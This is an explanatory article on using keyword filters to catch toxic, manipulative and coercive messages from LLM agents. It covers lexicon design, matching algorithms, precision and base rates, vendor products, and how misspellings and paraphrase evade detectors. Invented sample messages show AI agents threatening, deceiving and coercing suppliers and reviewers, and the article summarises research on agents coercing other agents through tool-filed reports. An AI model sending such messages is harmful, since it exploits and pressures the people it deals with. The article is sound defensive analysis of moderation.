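# Keyword filtering of toxic, manipulative and coercive language in the outputs of LLM agents

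## Toxicity, manipulation and coercion in agent messages

A keyword filter flags any text that contains an entry from its lexicon, a fixed list of words, phrases or patterns. Companies that use AI systems to write support replies, emails or negotiation messages can run such a filter on each message before sending it, in the hope of stopping insults, threats and psychological pressure. For the same purpose, they can use learned classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to score a text for a category of harm, or LLM judges, which are language models that receive a written policy and assess whether a text violates it.

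How well any of these works depends a great deal on the kind of harm. Take an invented message from an AI purchasing agent to a small supplier:

> Thank you for your patience with this. If you can confirm the lower price by Friday, we will release the payment for your March invoice the same day. Otherwise I am afraid it will have to stay on hold.

Suppose the supplier delivered in March, the buyer accepted the goods and the invoice is overdue. The buyer then owes the money whatever happens to the price, and the sender is using the debt to extract a discount. A word list would find no insult, slur or violent verb in the message. The only word with a hint of menace is "afraid", which is there as a courtesy. An operator could add "on hold" to the lexicon, but the filter would then also stop routine notices that a payment is on hold because of a missing tax form.

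### From the model to the recipient

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task over several steps, sending messages and using tools to do things such as check a calendar, file a report or release a payment.

Some of an agent's messages go to the user who set the task or opened the chat. *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025), which presents a system for checking the psychological safety of chatbot replies, lists crisis helplines and peer-support companions among the services that now run on LLMs, so these users may be in a fragile state. Other messages go to third parties, such as a supplier, who may never have chosen to deal with an AI system. Agents also increasingly write to other agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds test environments around such exchanges, including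 one where an agent submits code to a reviewing agent and another where two scheduling assistants bargain over a meeting slot for different team leads. In the scheduling case, the recipient is software, but the outcome still affects the team leads' schedules.

An output filter checks a model's draft before it reaches the recipient. The program that runs the agent passes the draft to the filter, which returns a flag or a score. The program then sends the message, blocks it, asks the model for another version or puts it in a queue for a person. Luo describes checks of this kind as sitting around the model rather than inside it, unlike safety training, which changes the model itself. A company can therefore use a filter even with a model it can reach only through a provider's interface, and can update or audit the filter without changing the model.

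The filter's position also limits the information it receives. In the simplest arrangement, it sees only the text of one message. The overdue invoice that makes the supplier message coercive is recorded in the accounting system. An operator can give the filter the earlier conversation or the account record, which an LLM judge might be able to use, but a word list can make little use of either.

A filter that checks only messages also misses harm done through tool calls. An agent can file a damaging report about someone and follow it with a courteous note, and the filter will check only the note. This is a realistic worry because Smith and colleagues gave their agents tools for filing such reports in the coercion tests, and the recipient learned of the reports through system alerts.

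### Toxicity and four kinds of influence

Toxicity is rude, insulting, hateful or abusive language. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of film dialogues labelled for manipulation, similarly uses "toxic speech" as an umbrella term for rude, disrespectful or offensive language. Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion, by contrast, are ways of getting someone to do something. In the invented examples below, one agent tries all of these on the same reviewer to get a piece of code approved.

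| Term | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Insults or demeans the recipient | "Only an idiot would reject this code." |
| Persuasion | Gives information, arguments or framings that the recipient can weigh | "The flaw needs local access, which this server does not allow, so the risk is low." |
| Deception | Gives the recipient a false belief | "The security team approved this yesterday." (It did not.) |
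| Manipulation | Deceives, pressures or exploits a weakness where a reason should be | "You have put three days into this review. Rejecting it now would throw them away." |
| Coercion | Threatens or imposes a cost | "If I don't have your approval by noon, I will report you to your manager." |

Smith and colleagues distinguish persuasion, deception and coercion by how each affects the recipient's decision. Persuasion changes beliefs or preferences so that the recipient comes to prefer the requested action. Deception works through false beliefs, and to do it well a sender has to know what the recipient cannot check and keep the story consistent. Coercion can leave the recipient's view of the action itself unchanged. For example, a code reviewer may still think the code is unsafe but approve it because refusing would now bring them harm. Smith and colleagues extend this to software recipients.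 An AI agent may feel nothing, but it depends on finishing its task, on its tools and on its performance record, and a sender can put any of these at risk.

Real messages mix the types. A threat may come with an argument that makes it easier to give in, or a lie may persuade the recipient that complying is the only option.

Manipulation has the least settled definition of these terms. Smith and colleagues list it as one persuasion technique, the exploitation of biases such as the sunk cost fallacy (the urge to continue because one has already spent so much, as in the example about three days of review). Luo uses a wider definition that includes deceptive, coercive and psychologically exploitative strategies. Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as language that influences or controls someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. For deciding whether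 a message may go out, Luo's wider definition is probably more useful, because lies and guilt trips are both used in place of a reason. But even careful readers have trouble telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion. When Smith and colleagues asked people to check the labels that an LLM grader had assigned, the raters rejected around a third of the findings of manipulation, compared with around a fifth for most of the other persuasion techniques.

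These definitions suggest why a lexicon suits toxicity better than manipulation or coercion. Toxicity is mostly a property of the wording, while manipulation and coercion depend on how a message affects the recipient's beliefs or options, which can vary greatly between recipients even when the words are the same. "Only an idiot would reject this code" is an insult whoever sends it and whatever the state of the code. An honest agent would write the deceptive line in the table word for word if the security team had approved. Whether the coercive line is a threat depends partly on the sender's role. A coordinating agent may have a standing duty to report late reviews, in which case the sentence looks more like notice than a threat.

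Toxic messages do not always contain openly abusive words. "Someone with your background was never going to follow this" is an insult, but none of its words belongs on a blocklist. Researchers call this implicit toxicity, and keyword filters have some of the same difficulty with it as with manipulation. Toxicity and manipulation also overlap, since intimidation is often both manipulative and openly abusive.

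Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that manipulation leaves few marks on the surface of a text. They had three annotators read each of several thousand film dialogues and say whether it contained manipulation. In the 2,915 dialogues on which all three agreed, a model that labels emotions found similar distributions in the manipulative and harmless dialogues, with joy and anger the most common in both. Numerical representations that place texts of similar meaning close together did not separate the two groups either. Some of this overlap comes from how the team chose the dialogues. All of them had been selected for suspicious phrases or patterns, so the harmless ones were closer to manipulation than a random sample of conversation would be. The annotators had the whole dialogue, while a filter often has only one message, yet their agreement was 0.596 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1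 is perfect, which the team calls moderate.

### A legal definition that names no words

European law also identifies manipulation by technique and effect. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

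None of this can be captured in a lexicon. The Act does not define "manipulative" or "deceptive". *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, non-binding advice from February 2025, describes manipulative techniques by their function. They aim to steer behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically through cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. A likely effect on behaviour is enough, even if nobody intends it, and a system may pick up such techniques from its training data. The Commission also cites a consumer law ruling that accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, so even perfect fact-checking would not settle every case. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information,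 and leaves people able to judge for themselves.

The article also has gaps as a standard for agent messages. It protects persons, so it seems to cover pressure on another software agent only where people feel the consequences. Its threshold of significant harm excludes much petty manipulation. An open threat also fits the wording awkwardly, since the supplier in the opening example fully understands the offer but faces worse consequences for refusing it. The Commission mentions coercion when it explains what distorting behaviour means, which leaves room for such cases, but how much is not yet clear from practice. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, while the rules for enforcing it were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states at the relevant meeting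 saw no need yet to amend the list of prohibitions, citing the lack of concrete cases.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

People can label a sample of messages using whatever definition the operator adopts, then compare their labels with the filter's flags. In this invented example, an agent sends 10,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful, and the counts are as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
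|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, which is 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, which is 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, which is 60 of 258, or about 23%. The base rate is the share of all texts that are harmful, which is 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

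People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. This filter makes a mistake on only one harmless message in fifty, which sounds good, and yet more than three quarters of its alarms are false, because harmless messages are so much more common. The general relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same recall and false positive rate, the filter's precision is about 77% when 10% of messages are harmful, but about 3% when only 0.1% are. At 3% precision, a reviewer would open more than thirty flagged messages to find one harmful one.

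While building their dataset, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, to pick out manipulative dialogues from a large collection of film scripts. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and found that only 464 were manipulative, a precision of about 34%. Recall cannot be calculated from this count because that would require checking the dialogues the model did not flag.

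The mix of texts in a test set can also make a detector look better than it is. In the 2,915 dialogues on which all of Wang's annotators agreed, manipulative dialogues outnumber the rest by 2.24 to 1, so about 69% are manipulative. A detector that flagged every dialogue would have about 69% precision and 100% recall on that set, but its precision on the 10,000 agent messages above would be 1%.

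## How a keyword filter decides

A keyword filter handles a draft message in four steps. It normalises the text, searches it for entries from the lexicon, turns any matches into a decision and takes an action such as blocking the message. It doesn't interpret the message's meaning, so the result depends on the lexicon entries and matching rules that people choose. The examples below use an invented lexicon with three entries: "idiot", "kill" and "you don't have a choice".

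### Normalising the text

A computer compares text character by character, so it treats "Idiot" and "idiot" as different words. Filters usually convert both the message and the entries in their list to lower case before comparing them. Apostrophes need similar treatment because they can be straight or curly, and "don't" typed with one kind will not match "don't" typed with the other. Line breaks and double spaces can also prevent a phrase from matching.

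Products differ in how they treat case and punctuation. The filter that *Denied words* describes, on the help site of the chatbot company Ingenious, ignores both. ByteChef's *Keywords* documents a filter for AI agents in a workflow tool. That filter ignores case by default but treats punctuation as part of an entry, so if an operator types a stray comma after a word, the entry matches only where the word has a comma after it.

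Ignoring case can cause false matches. If a company has a secret project called Compass and lists the name, a filter that ignores case will also flag every message about an ordinary compass. ByteChef lets operators turn on case-sensitive matching for such entries.

The order of operations also matters when a system masks personal data. ByteChef searches the original text for keywords before other detectors replace email addresses and passwords with placeholders. Otherwise, as ByteChef explains, masking an email address could remove a listed word before the keyword check ran.

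### Finding the entries

The simplest method is substring matching, which finds a match wherever an entry's characters appear in sequence. The entry "kill" therefore matches "killed" and "killing", which the operator probably wants, but also "painkiller" and "skills". An agent that writes to job applicants would often trigger this filter by mentioning skills.

Whole-word matching avoids this. In ByteChef's version, an entry matches only if no letter, digit or underscore comes directly before or after it, so "cat" matches "the cat sat" and "cat!" but not "cats" or "category". "Skills" therefore no longer triggers the entry "kill", but "killed" and "idiots" no longer match "kill" and "idiot" either, so the operator has to list each form separately. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* documents a gateway between applications and AI models in which whole-word matching is on by default and can be switched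 off. The ready-made word lists in LiteLLM, another such gateway, use whole-word matching for single words and substring matching for phrases. That seems a sensible compromise, since a long phrase seldom appears inside unrelated text by accident.

A regular expression is a compact notation for a set of strings. For example, `\bkill(s|ed|ing)?\b` matches "kill", "kills", "killed" and "killing" as whole words, and `you (don't|do not) have (a|any) choice` covers four wordings of the example phrase. Regular expressions work particularly well for text with a fixed format, such as the employee numbers in an example from LiteLLM's documentation, which consist of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits. However, regular expressions are harder to read than plain words, and a small mistake can make a pattern match far too much or nothing.

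A lexicon can include phrases to catch expressions whose individual words are harmless. "You", "have" and "choice" aren't worth blocking on their own, but the five-word phrase "you don't have a choice" often puts pressure on someone. Some products don't accept entries that long. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models, limits word filter entries in its console to three words (AWS, *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*). An operator could shorten the example to "have a choice", but the filter would then flag "You have a choice of two delivery dates". Shortening it to "don't have a" would flag "We don't have a record of that invoice."

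### Searching for thousands of entries at once

A filter can search for the entries one at a time. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist*, documentation for a filter that checks requests to AI models, describes this method and reports that checking a typical input against a list of 100 words takes about 10 microseconds. If the time grows in proportion to the list, 10,000 entries would take about a millisecond. An LLM often needs seconds to write a message, so even this slow method would rarely delay an agent noticeably.

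A service that checks very large volumes of text can search for all entries in a single pass, using an algorithm that Aho and Corasick described in *Efficient String Matching* (1975). The algorithm first combines the entries into one machine, whose states stand for the beginnings of entries. With the example lexicon, the machine has states for "k", "ki", "kil" and "kill", and similar sequences for "idiot" and for the phrase. The three entries have 32 characters in total and no shared beginnings, so the machine has 33 states, including the starting state.

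The machine then reads the message one character at a time. If the next character continues the current entry, the machine moves one state forward. Otherwise, it falls back to the longest ending of what it has just read that also begins an entry, and tries the character again from there.

| Character read | State afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| k | "k" | Possible start of "kill" |
| i | "ki" | "kill" continues |
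| d | "id" | "kill" fails, so the machine falls back to "i" and continues with "idiot" |
| n | start | "idiot" fails |
| e | start | No entry begins with "e" |
| y | "y" | Possible start of "you don't have a choice" |

At the letter "d", the machine can continue matching "idiot" without rereading the "i", because the fallback link already records that "ki" ends with the first letter of "idiot". When the machine reaches the end of an entry, it reports a match. A filter meant to match only whole words can then check the characters on either side.

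The machine makes at most 2*n* moves on a message of *n* characters, whether the lexicon has three entries or 10,000. Each character lengthens the current partial match by at most one, and each fallback shortens it by at least one, so the machine cannot fall back more often than it reads characters. A machine for a longer lexicon takes more memory and more time to build, in proportion to the total length of the entries, but the operator builds it only when the lexicon changes. Reporting the matches takes extra time if there are many of them. The algorithm made searches 5 to 10 times faster in the library search program where Aho and Corasick used it.

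Regular expressions need a different search program. Search speed depends on the patterns and on that program, and some badly written patterns can take a very long time on certain texts.

### From matches to a decision

Under the basic rule, a single entry is enough for a flag. With *L* for the lexicon and *t* for the normalised text:

flag(*t*) = 1 if some entry of *L* occurs in *t*, and 0 otherwise

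Luo used this rule for the word-list detectors in DialogGuard, with a separate list for each category of harm. A filter that follows the rule can stop at the first match, as PromptGate does.

Suppose an agent sends the six messages below to a code reviewer who is free to approve or reject a software release. The third column gives a human judgement of each message, which the filter does not have.

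| | Message | Harmful? | Matching entry | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "You are an idiot." | Yes | idiot | Yes |
| B | "Kill the stalled process and restart the server." | No | kill | Yes |
| C | "You don't have a choice, approve it today." | Yes | you don't have a choice | Yes |
| D | "Approving it today is the only option open to you." | Yes | None | No |
| E | "If you reject the release, I will report the delay to your manager under your name." | Yes | None | No |
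| F | "The customer wrote 'you are an idiot' in the ticket." | No | idiot | Yes |

The filter flags four messages, two of which are harmful (A and C), so its precision is 50%. It finds two of the four harmful messages, so its recall is also 50%. It flags both harmless messages. One uses "kill" in the ordinary technical sense of stopping a program, and the other, about the ticket, only repeats what a customer wrote. Of the two harmful messages it misses, one makes the same false claim as C in other words, and the other threatens the reviewer without using any listed word. These six messages illustrate the kinds of error, not how often each occurs in real traffic.

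A weighted rule gives each entry a number and adds up the matches. If *w*(*e*) is the weight of entry *e* and *n*(*e*, *t*) is the number of times it occurs in the text, then:

score(*t*) = sum over all entries *e* of *w*(*e*) × *n*(*e*, *t*)

The filter flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose "idiot" has a weight of 3, the phrase a weight of 2 and "kill" a weight of 1, with a threshold of 2. The instruction to kill a process now scores 1 and passes. The filter flags A, C and F, which raises precision to about 67% and leaves recall at 50%. But "I will kill you" also scores 1 and passes, while a maintenance report that uses "kill" twice is flagged. The operator can prevent that false positive by counting each entry only once per message. No choice of weights lets the filter catch D or E, because they contain no entries and always score zero.

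People can set the weights by hand or calculate them from labelled examples. Calculating them from examples makes the filter a simple learned classifier.

LiteLLM assigns a severity to each keyword in its ready-made categories, and the operator chooses the lowest severity that should block a message. Severities are not summed, so several mild words do not count as a severe one. LiteLLM also accepts exception phrases for known harmless uses, but these can be as narrow as the entries themselves. An exception for "kill the process" would not cover message B, because "stalled" comes in between. OpenGuard's *Keyword Filter*, documentation for a similar tool, describes an option to require all the listed keywords in a message instead of any one of them. This would make sense for a pair of words that are suspicious only together.

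### Acting on a flag

The simplest action is to block the message. Bedrock then replaces it with a message written by the operator. Ingenious discards the model's text, and the operator's script continues with a passage for this situation. The replacement needs some thought when an agent is halfway through a task, because a supplier waiting for an answer about an invoice may receive a general apology or nothing at all.

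According to Microsoft, a request that contains a listed term produces an error in Foundry, its platform for running AI models. If the term appears in the model's reply, the call counts as successful, but the reply stops at the match and includes a note that a filter intervened. An agent program that checks only for errors could then send an incomplete message.

Redaction replaces the matching words with a placeholder and sends the rest. This works well for a card number or a project name, because the words themselves are the sensitive information. It does much less for an insult. Message A would read "You are an" followed by a placeholder, and most readers could guess what kind of word was missing. Message C would still include the instruction for the reviewer to approve the release today.

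The program can also have the model rewrite the message, but the new draft may avoid the listed word and still pressure the recipient. If the program includes the matching entry in its request, the model can leave out that specific word.

With logging, the filter records the match and sends the message unchanged. LiteLLM has a mode that does only this. An operator can use it to test a new entry on real messages and count how many harmless ones it would have stopped. The logs need protection. AWS warns that blocked content can appear in Bedrock's logs as plain text, so if an operator blocks confidential terms, the logs may contain them.

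Some applications show a reply while the model is still writing it. LiteLLM can check these replies piece by piece, but a person may have read the beginning before the filter finds a match near the end. A phrase can also start in one piece and finish in the next, so the filter has to carry partial matches over to the next piece. An agent that sends complete emails avoids both problems because its filter can check the whole draft before it is sent.

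### Where the entries come from

Operators can often start from an existing list of swear words. PromptGate advises against writing one from scratch and mentions open-source profanity dictionaries as an alternative. AWS maintains Bedrock's profanity list and updates it according to "conventional definitions of profanity". Microsoft offers a ready-made English profanity list for both requests and replies. Such lists save work, but when a provider updates its list, the filter's results can change without any action by the operator.

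Hate-speech lexicons contain slurs and demeaning expressions, often sorted by the group they target. LiteLLM has separate categories for race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, among others. According to its documentation, these categories catch explicit discriminatory language but may also flag legitimate discussion. For race, the documentation suggests blocking only the most severe entries in consumer applications, because educational material and news may discuss the subject.

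Manipulation has no comparable stock of conventional words, and Luo wrote DialogGuard's manipulation lexicon by hand. Luo followed three principles, which also applied to the lexicons for privacy violations and discrimination:

- **Precision before coverage.** An entry has to be a strong sign of the harm. Luo left out words with many harmless uses, including "manipulate", "secretly" and "propaganda".
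- **Entries specific to each harm.** Luo brainstormed expressions that would directly carry out the behaviour in each definition, then revised the lists after reading sample replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of AI-written replies with human safety labels.
- **Phrases as well as single words.** The lists include "you don't have a choice", "if you really loved me" and "you people", whose force is hard to capture in any single word.

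Leaving out "manipulate" makes sense because people rarely use the word when they manipulate others. It is more likely to appear in advice about a controlling partner or in instructions for editing a spreadsheet. A word that is too ambiguous to list by itself can still be useful in a phrase. Luo excluded "secretly" as a single entry, but the privacy list contains "secretly monitor".

The principles are harder to follow than they look. The published extract from the privacy list also includes "phishing", "malware" and "data breach". These words name topics, so a reply that teaches someone to recognise a phishing email would probably contain at least one. DialogGuard also matches substrings and ignores case, so the entry "You people" would flag "I can't give you people's home addresses", which is what a careful agent should write.

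The lists also reflect the conversations Luo had in mind. "If you really loved me" is a plausible line from a companion chatbot but not from a purchasing agent. A company that wanted a similar lexicon for supplier negotiations would have to collect phrases from its own messages, preferably including harmless messages, to see which phrases also have ordinary uses. Favouring precision also means missing more manipulative replies. In Luo's tests, the manipulation list raised no false alarms but found only about one in seven of them.

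### Word lists in current products

Large providers still offer word lists, usually alongside other safeguards. AWS's *AI guardrails in Amazon Quick* describes the controls on chat agents in Quick, a workplace AI product. Quick screens user requests for hate speech, insults and similar content, gives its model safety instructions, and limits which data and actions each person can use. It blocks no specific words by default, but administrators can add words and phrases for it to block in both requests and replies.

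The limits on these lists vary widely. The example phrase has five words and 23 characters, so it fits in some products but not others.

| Product | Maximum number of entries | Maximum length of an entry | Room for "you don't have a choice"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Quick | 50 | 36 characters | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | 10,000 | 3 words (in the console) | No |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 across all lists | 128 characters | Yes |
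| Microsoft Foundry | 10,000 per list | 1,000 characters | Yes |

Fifty entries are enough for a few competitor and project names but would be too few for a profanity dictionary, especially if each word needed several forms.

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's service for checking text and images, uses trained classifiers to detect hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. Microsoft considers them sufficient for most content moderation and offers blocklists for adding terms that matter to a particular customer. Developers can have the service stop as soon as it finds a listed term, which skips the classifiers but leaves the operator without their severity scores.

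The makers of smaller tools recommend word lists for similar jobs. PromptGate suggests them for competitors, code names, regulated terms and profanity, and advises against them for broad instructions such as "don't talk about politics". It also warns that a list works in several languages only if someone adds the equivalent words in each. ByteChef recommends a language model with a classification prompt for catching misspellings, paraphrases or indirect mentions. LiteLLM's ready-made categories include insults and several kinds of discrimination, but not manipulation or coercion.

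### Cost, speed and a visible reason

A word list needs no training data, special hardware or payment per message. It can run on the same computer as the agent, as LiteLLM's does, so the operator need not send confidential drafts to another company for checking. PromptGate describes the cost of its check as "free" compared with a call to a model provider. It is therefore practical to check every draft from an agent that sends many messages, including drafts not worth paying a second language model to read.

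The filter is also deterministic, so the same text, lexicon and settings always produce the same result. An operator can keep a file of test messages, run the filter on them after every edit to the lexicon and see exactly which decisions changed. Adding "deadline" to the lexicon cannot affect a message that does not contain the word, whereas a change to a learned classifier can alter its scores for unrelated texts.

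The filter can show exactly why it flagged a message. Azure AI Content Safety returns the entry that matched, and AWS documents a similar record for Bedrock that includes the matching word and the action taken. A manager with no technical training can see that "kill" stopped the server instruction, recognise the mistake and remove or narrow the entry. The explanation can also leak information if it reaches an outsider. PromptGate's error message names the matching word, which its documentation warns is a problem when the list itself is sensitive.

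Even a simple keyword filter can be misconfigured. In PromptGate, a project's own list replaces the company-wide one, so an administrator who adds a single competitor for one project also turns off every company-wide entry for that project. If LiteLLM rejects the location of a custom word list, it skips the file and runs that category with no rules, although the startup log records the problem. ByteChef instead treats an empty list as an error. The file of test messages would reveal all of these faults if it includes some messages the filter should block.

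## Misspellings, paraphrase and false alarms

A keyword filter fails when a message is harmful but contains no listed word, or contains a listed word but is harmless. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), an overview of detection methods, mentions that a lexicon cannot detect hate speech that contains no slurs, and that a slur does not necessarily make a text hate speech. The filter made each kind of mistake twice among the six messages to the code reviewer.

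When a keyword filter misses harmful text, the operator's options depend on how much of the listed word remains in the text. A misspelt insult keeps most of the word, so a better search can often find it. A paraphrase may contain none of the word, yet state the harmful thing just as openly. An implicit insult does not state the offensive claim at all, so the reader has to infer it.

### Altered spelling

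Exact matching fails if a single character differs, so the entry "idiot" does not match "idot" or "idiooot". Normalising the text before the search can undo some of these changes. A filter can convert everything to lower case, shorten runs of repeated letters, replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters and drop stray punctuation inside words. It has to apply the same rules to the lexicon. If double letters become single in the text, for example, the entry "kill" must become "kil" to match. These rules can also make different words identical. Without double letters, "butt" becomes "but", so a filter with "butt" in its lexicon would flag any text containing "but".

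Missing or swapped letters are harder to handle, because there is no character to replace. A filter can instead use approximate matching, which counts a word as a match if it is within a certain number of edits of an entry. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Idot" is one edit away from "idiot", but so is "idiom", and "kill" is one edit away from "bill", "fill" and "will". If an operator allowed one edit for every entry, the filter would block invoices that contain the word "bill". Longer entries have fewer ordinary words close to them, so it makes sense to allow edits only for those.

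Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tested approximate matching as a repair step for Perspective, Google's service for scoring the toxicity of comments. They took 24 comments that Perspective scored above 60% and generated 1,000 misspelt variants of each at two levels of distortion. Perspective's average score fell to 50% or less for 18 comments at the lower level and 22 at the higher. A second program searched each variant for a list of toxic terms and restored their normal spelling. This brought the average score back to within three percentage points of the original for 21 comments at the lower level and 20 at the higher. The repair roughly doubled processing time.

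Those conditions were close to ideal, because the list contained the toxic terms from these same 24 comments and the misspellings followed the scheme from the work that introduced the repair program. The repair also depends on a lexicon, so it can restore a distorted insult only if the lexicon lists it.

Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ContiGuard*. They took comments from Jigsaw, a widely used dataset of English comments with toxicity labels, and altered them in nine ways, with 1,294 test comments for each. Six alterations change the characters in a word, for example by repeating or removing letters. One replaces phrases with abbreviations or slang, and two surround the unchanged comment with other text. Nine existing detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, had average accuracies between 14.4% and 35.8% lower, in relative terms, on the altered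 comments than on ordinary text. On this yes-or-no task, Perspective averaged 64.73% accuracy and OpenAI's service 62.53%.

All nine detectors are learned models, so the test did not measure how a word list would perform, but some of the effect is predictable. An exact match fails whenever an alteration changes the listed word. Adding text around the comment makes no difference, because a keyword filter looks only for its entries.

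Training on altered text helps mostly with the same kind of alteration. When Kang and colleagues trained a detector on one kind, it did well on that kind but worse on almost all the others, often no better than guessing. Their own system, ContiGuard, learns the nine kinds one after another and uses an LLM to suggest what a distorted comment probably means. ContiGuard averaged 86.47%, but an ordinary detector trained on all nine kinds at once reached 85.88%, so most of the advantage over the existing detectors seems to come from having seen altered text in training. Losses may be smaller in practice than in this test, since Kang and colleagues describe the distortions that people write themselves as milder than those generated for the test.

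People also vary their vocabulary. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 620,045 posts about games, written between January 2024 and May 2025, from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. They focused mainly on otome games, a genre of romance games for women. An LLM-based detector identified the toxic posts in the otome communities and the words that made them toxic, finding 4,013 different expressions on Weibo and 606 on Reddit. The team then looked for ways these expressions differed from plain abuse.

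| Kind of variation | Share of toxic expressions on Weibo | Share on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.49% | 16.17% |
| Abbreviations | 6.58% | 5.11% |
| Substituted characters | 5.03% | 0.33% |
| Emoji | 1.79% | 1.16% |
| Any of these | 39.89% | 22.77% |

Normalisation could help mainly with the substituted characters, which make up about an eighth of the variation on Weibo. The slang needs new entries, written by someone who knows the community and will keep the list current. Some slang words also have an ordinary meaning. For example, Reddit users call a petty person "salty", but a filter with that entry would also flag recipes.

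These percentages count each expression once, however many posts contain it, so they do not measure how many toxic posts a word list would miss. Zhang and colleagues regard them as lower bounds because the count excludes toxic posts that their detector missed. Not all of this variation is an attempt to avoid moderation, since slang can also show that the writer belongs to the group.

An LLM agent normally uses standard spelling unless it copies a customer's words or imitates a casual style, so altered spelling is probably a smaller problem than paraphrase in outgoing business messages. However, none of these studies measured messages from agents.

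### Paraphrase

The entry "you don't have a choice" would miss the message "Approving it today is the only option open to you." An operator who notices this can add "the only option open to you" to the lexicon, but the two entries would still miss "I can't see another way forward than your approval" and "The question is when you approve, not whether." All four wordings mean that the reviewer can't refuse, yet the last shares only the word "you" with the original entry.

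A regular expression can match more wordings than a fixed phrase. A pattern with four positions and five alternatives in each matches 5⁴ = 625 wordings. But all 625 have the same sentence structure, and a sentence with a different structure needs another pattern. The same claim can be a statement or a question, take up one sentence or two, or refer back to an earlier message. Nobody can list all the ways of expressing a meaning, because they are unlimited.

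New entries still help, because some wordings are much more common than others and an operator can start with those. But each further entry catches fewer messages than the one before. Suppose a claim has 10,000 wordings, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A lexicon would then catch the following shares of messages.

| Wordings in the lexicon | Share of messages caught |
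|---|---|
| 10 most common | 30% |
| 100 most common | 53% |
| 1,000 most common | 76% |

Each tenfold increase in list length adds about 23 percentage points. The real distribution could be flatter or steeper. The calculation also favors the lexicon, because it assumes that the operator knows which wordings are most common and it stops at 10,000.

LLM agents may be particularly hard to filter by keyword, because a model can phrase the same demand differently in every message, whereas a person who writes the same kind of message many times tends to reuse phrases that a lexicon can include. A new version of the model may also tend to use different phrases, which would make even a lexicon built carefully from the agent's past messages less effective.

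Synonyms added later to a keyword list also tend to be more ambiguous than the first entries. "You don't have a choice" usually puts pressure on someone, but "the only option open to you" can appear in honest advice, such as "After midnight, the night bus is the only option open to you." Each added synonym will therefore catch fewer new harmful messages and flag more harmless ones.

### Implicit toxicity

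No synonym list would catch an implicit insult such as "I suppose we should be grateful that you managed to open the file", because the sentence contains no insulting word. An operator could add "grateful" or "managed to" to the list, but the filter would then flag many courteous business emails.

In 2023, learned classifiers often did no better than keyword filters, even though they take more of the text into account. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on replies written by GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three people judged whether each reply was toxic, and the team calculated how many of the toxic replies each detector missed. Two detectors were the commercial services from Google and OpenAI. Two were small classifiers, one trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about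 minorities, and one on BAD, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. The fifth was an early LLM judge, OpenAI's Davinci-003 model. For comparison, the table shows how many openly offensive tweets the detectors missed.

| Detector | Offensive tweets missed | Implicitly toxic replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14.10% | 96.69% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.20% | 96.69% |
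| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 14.40% | 75.14% |
| Classifier trained on BAD | 1.90% | 64.09% |
| Davinci-003 as a judge | 6.20% | 58.47% |

OpenAI's service also missed most of the offensive tweets, so implicit wording cannot fully explain its result. The other four recognised open abuse well but missed more than half of the implicit abuse. The classifier trained on BAD missed only about a fifth of the statements in ToxiGen, which are also mostly implicit, so these four were not merely matching words. Recognising the replies in Wen's test took more background knowledge or a better grasp of irony and other figurative language. When Wen's team added a written analysis of some difficult replies to Davinci-003's instructions, the model recognised those replies as toxic.

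Wen and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the BAD data plus 4,000 labelled replies from two models. Its recall on GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies was 82.32%, compared with 35.91% for the classifier trained on BAD alone. On the other model's replies, recall rose from 9.84% to 78.69%, but the team had built that set specifically to be difficult for the BAD classifier, so the first comparison is fairer. Recall on the older BAD conversations also rose, from 75.15% to 78.16%. Recall does not measure whether the new classifier also flagged more harmless replies.

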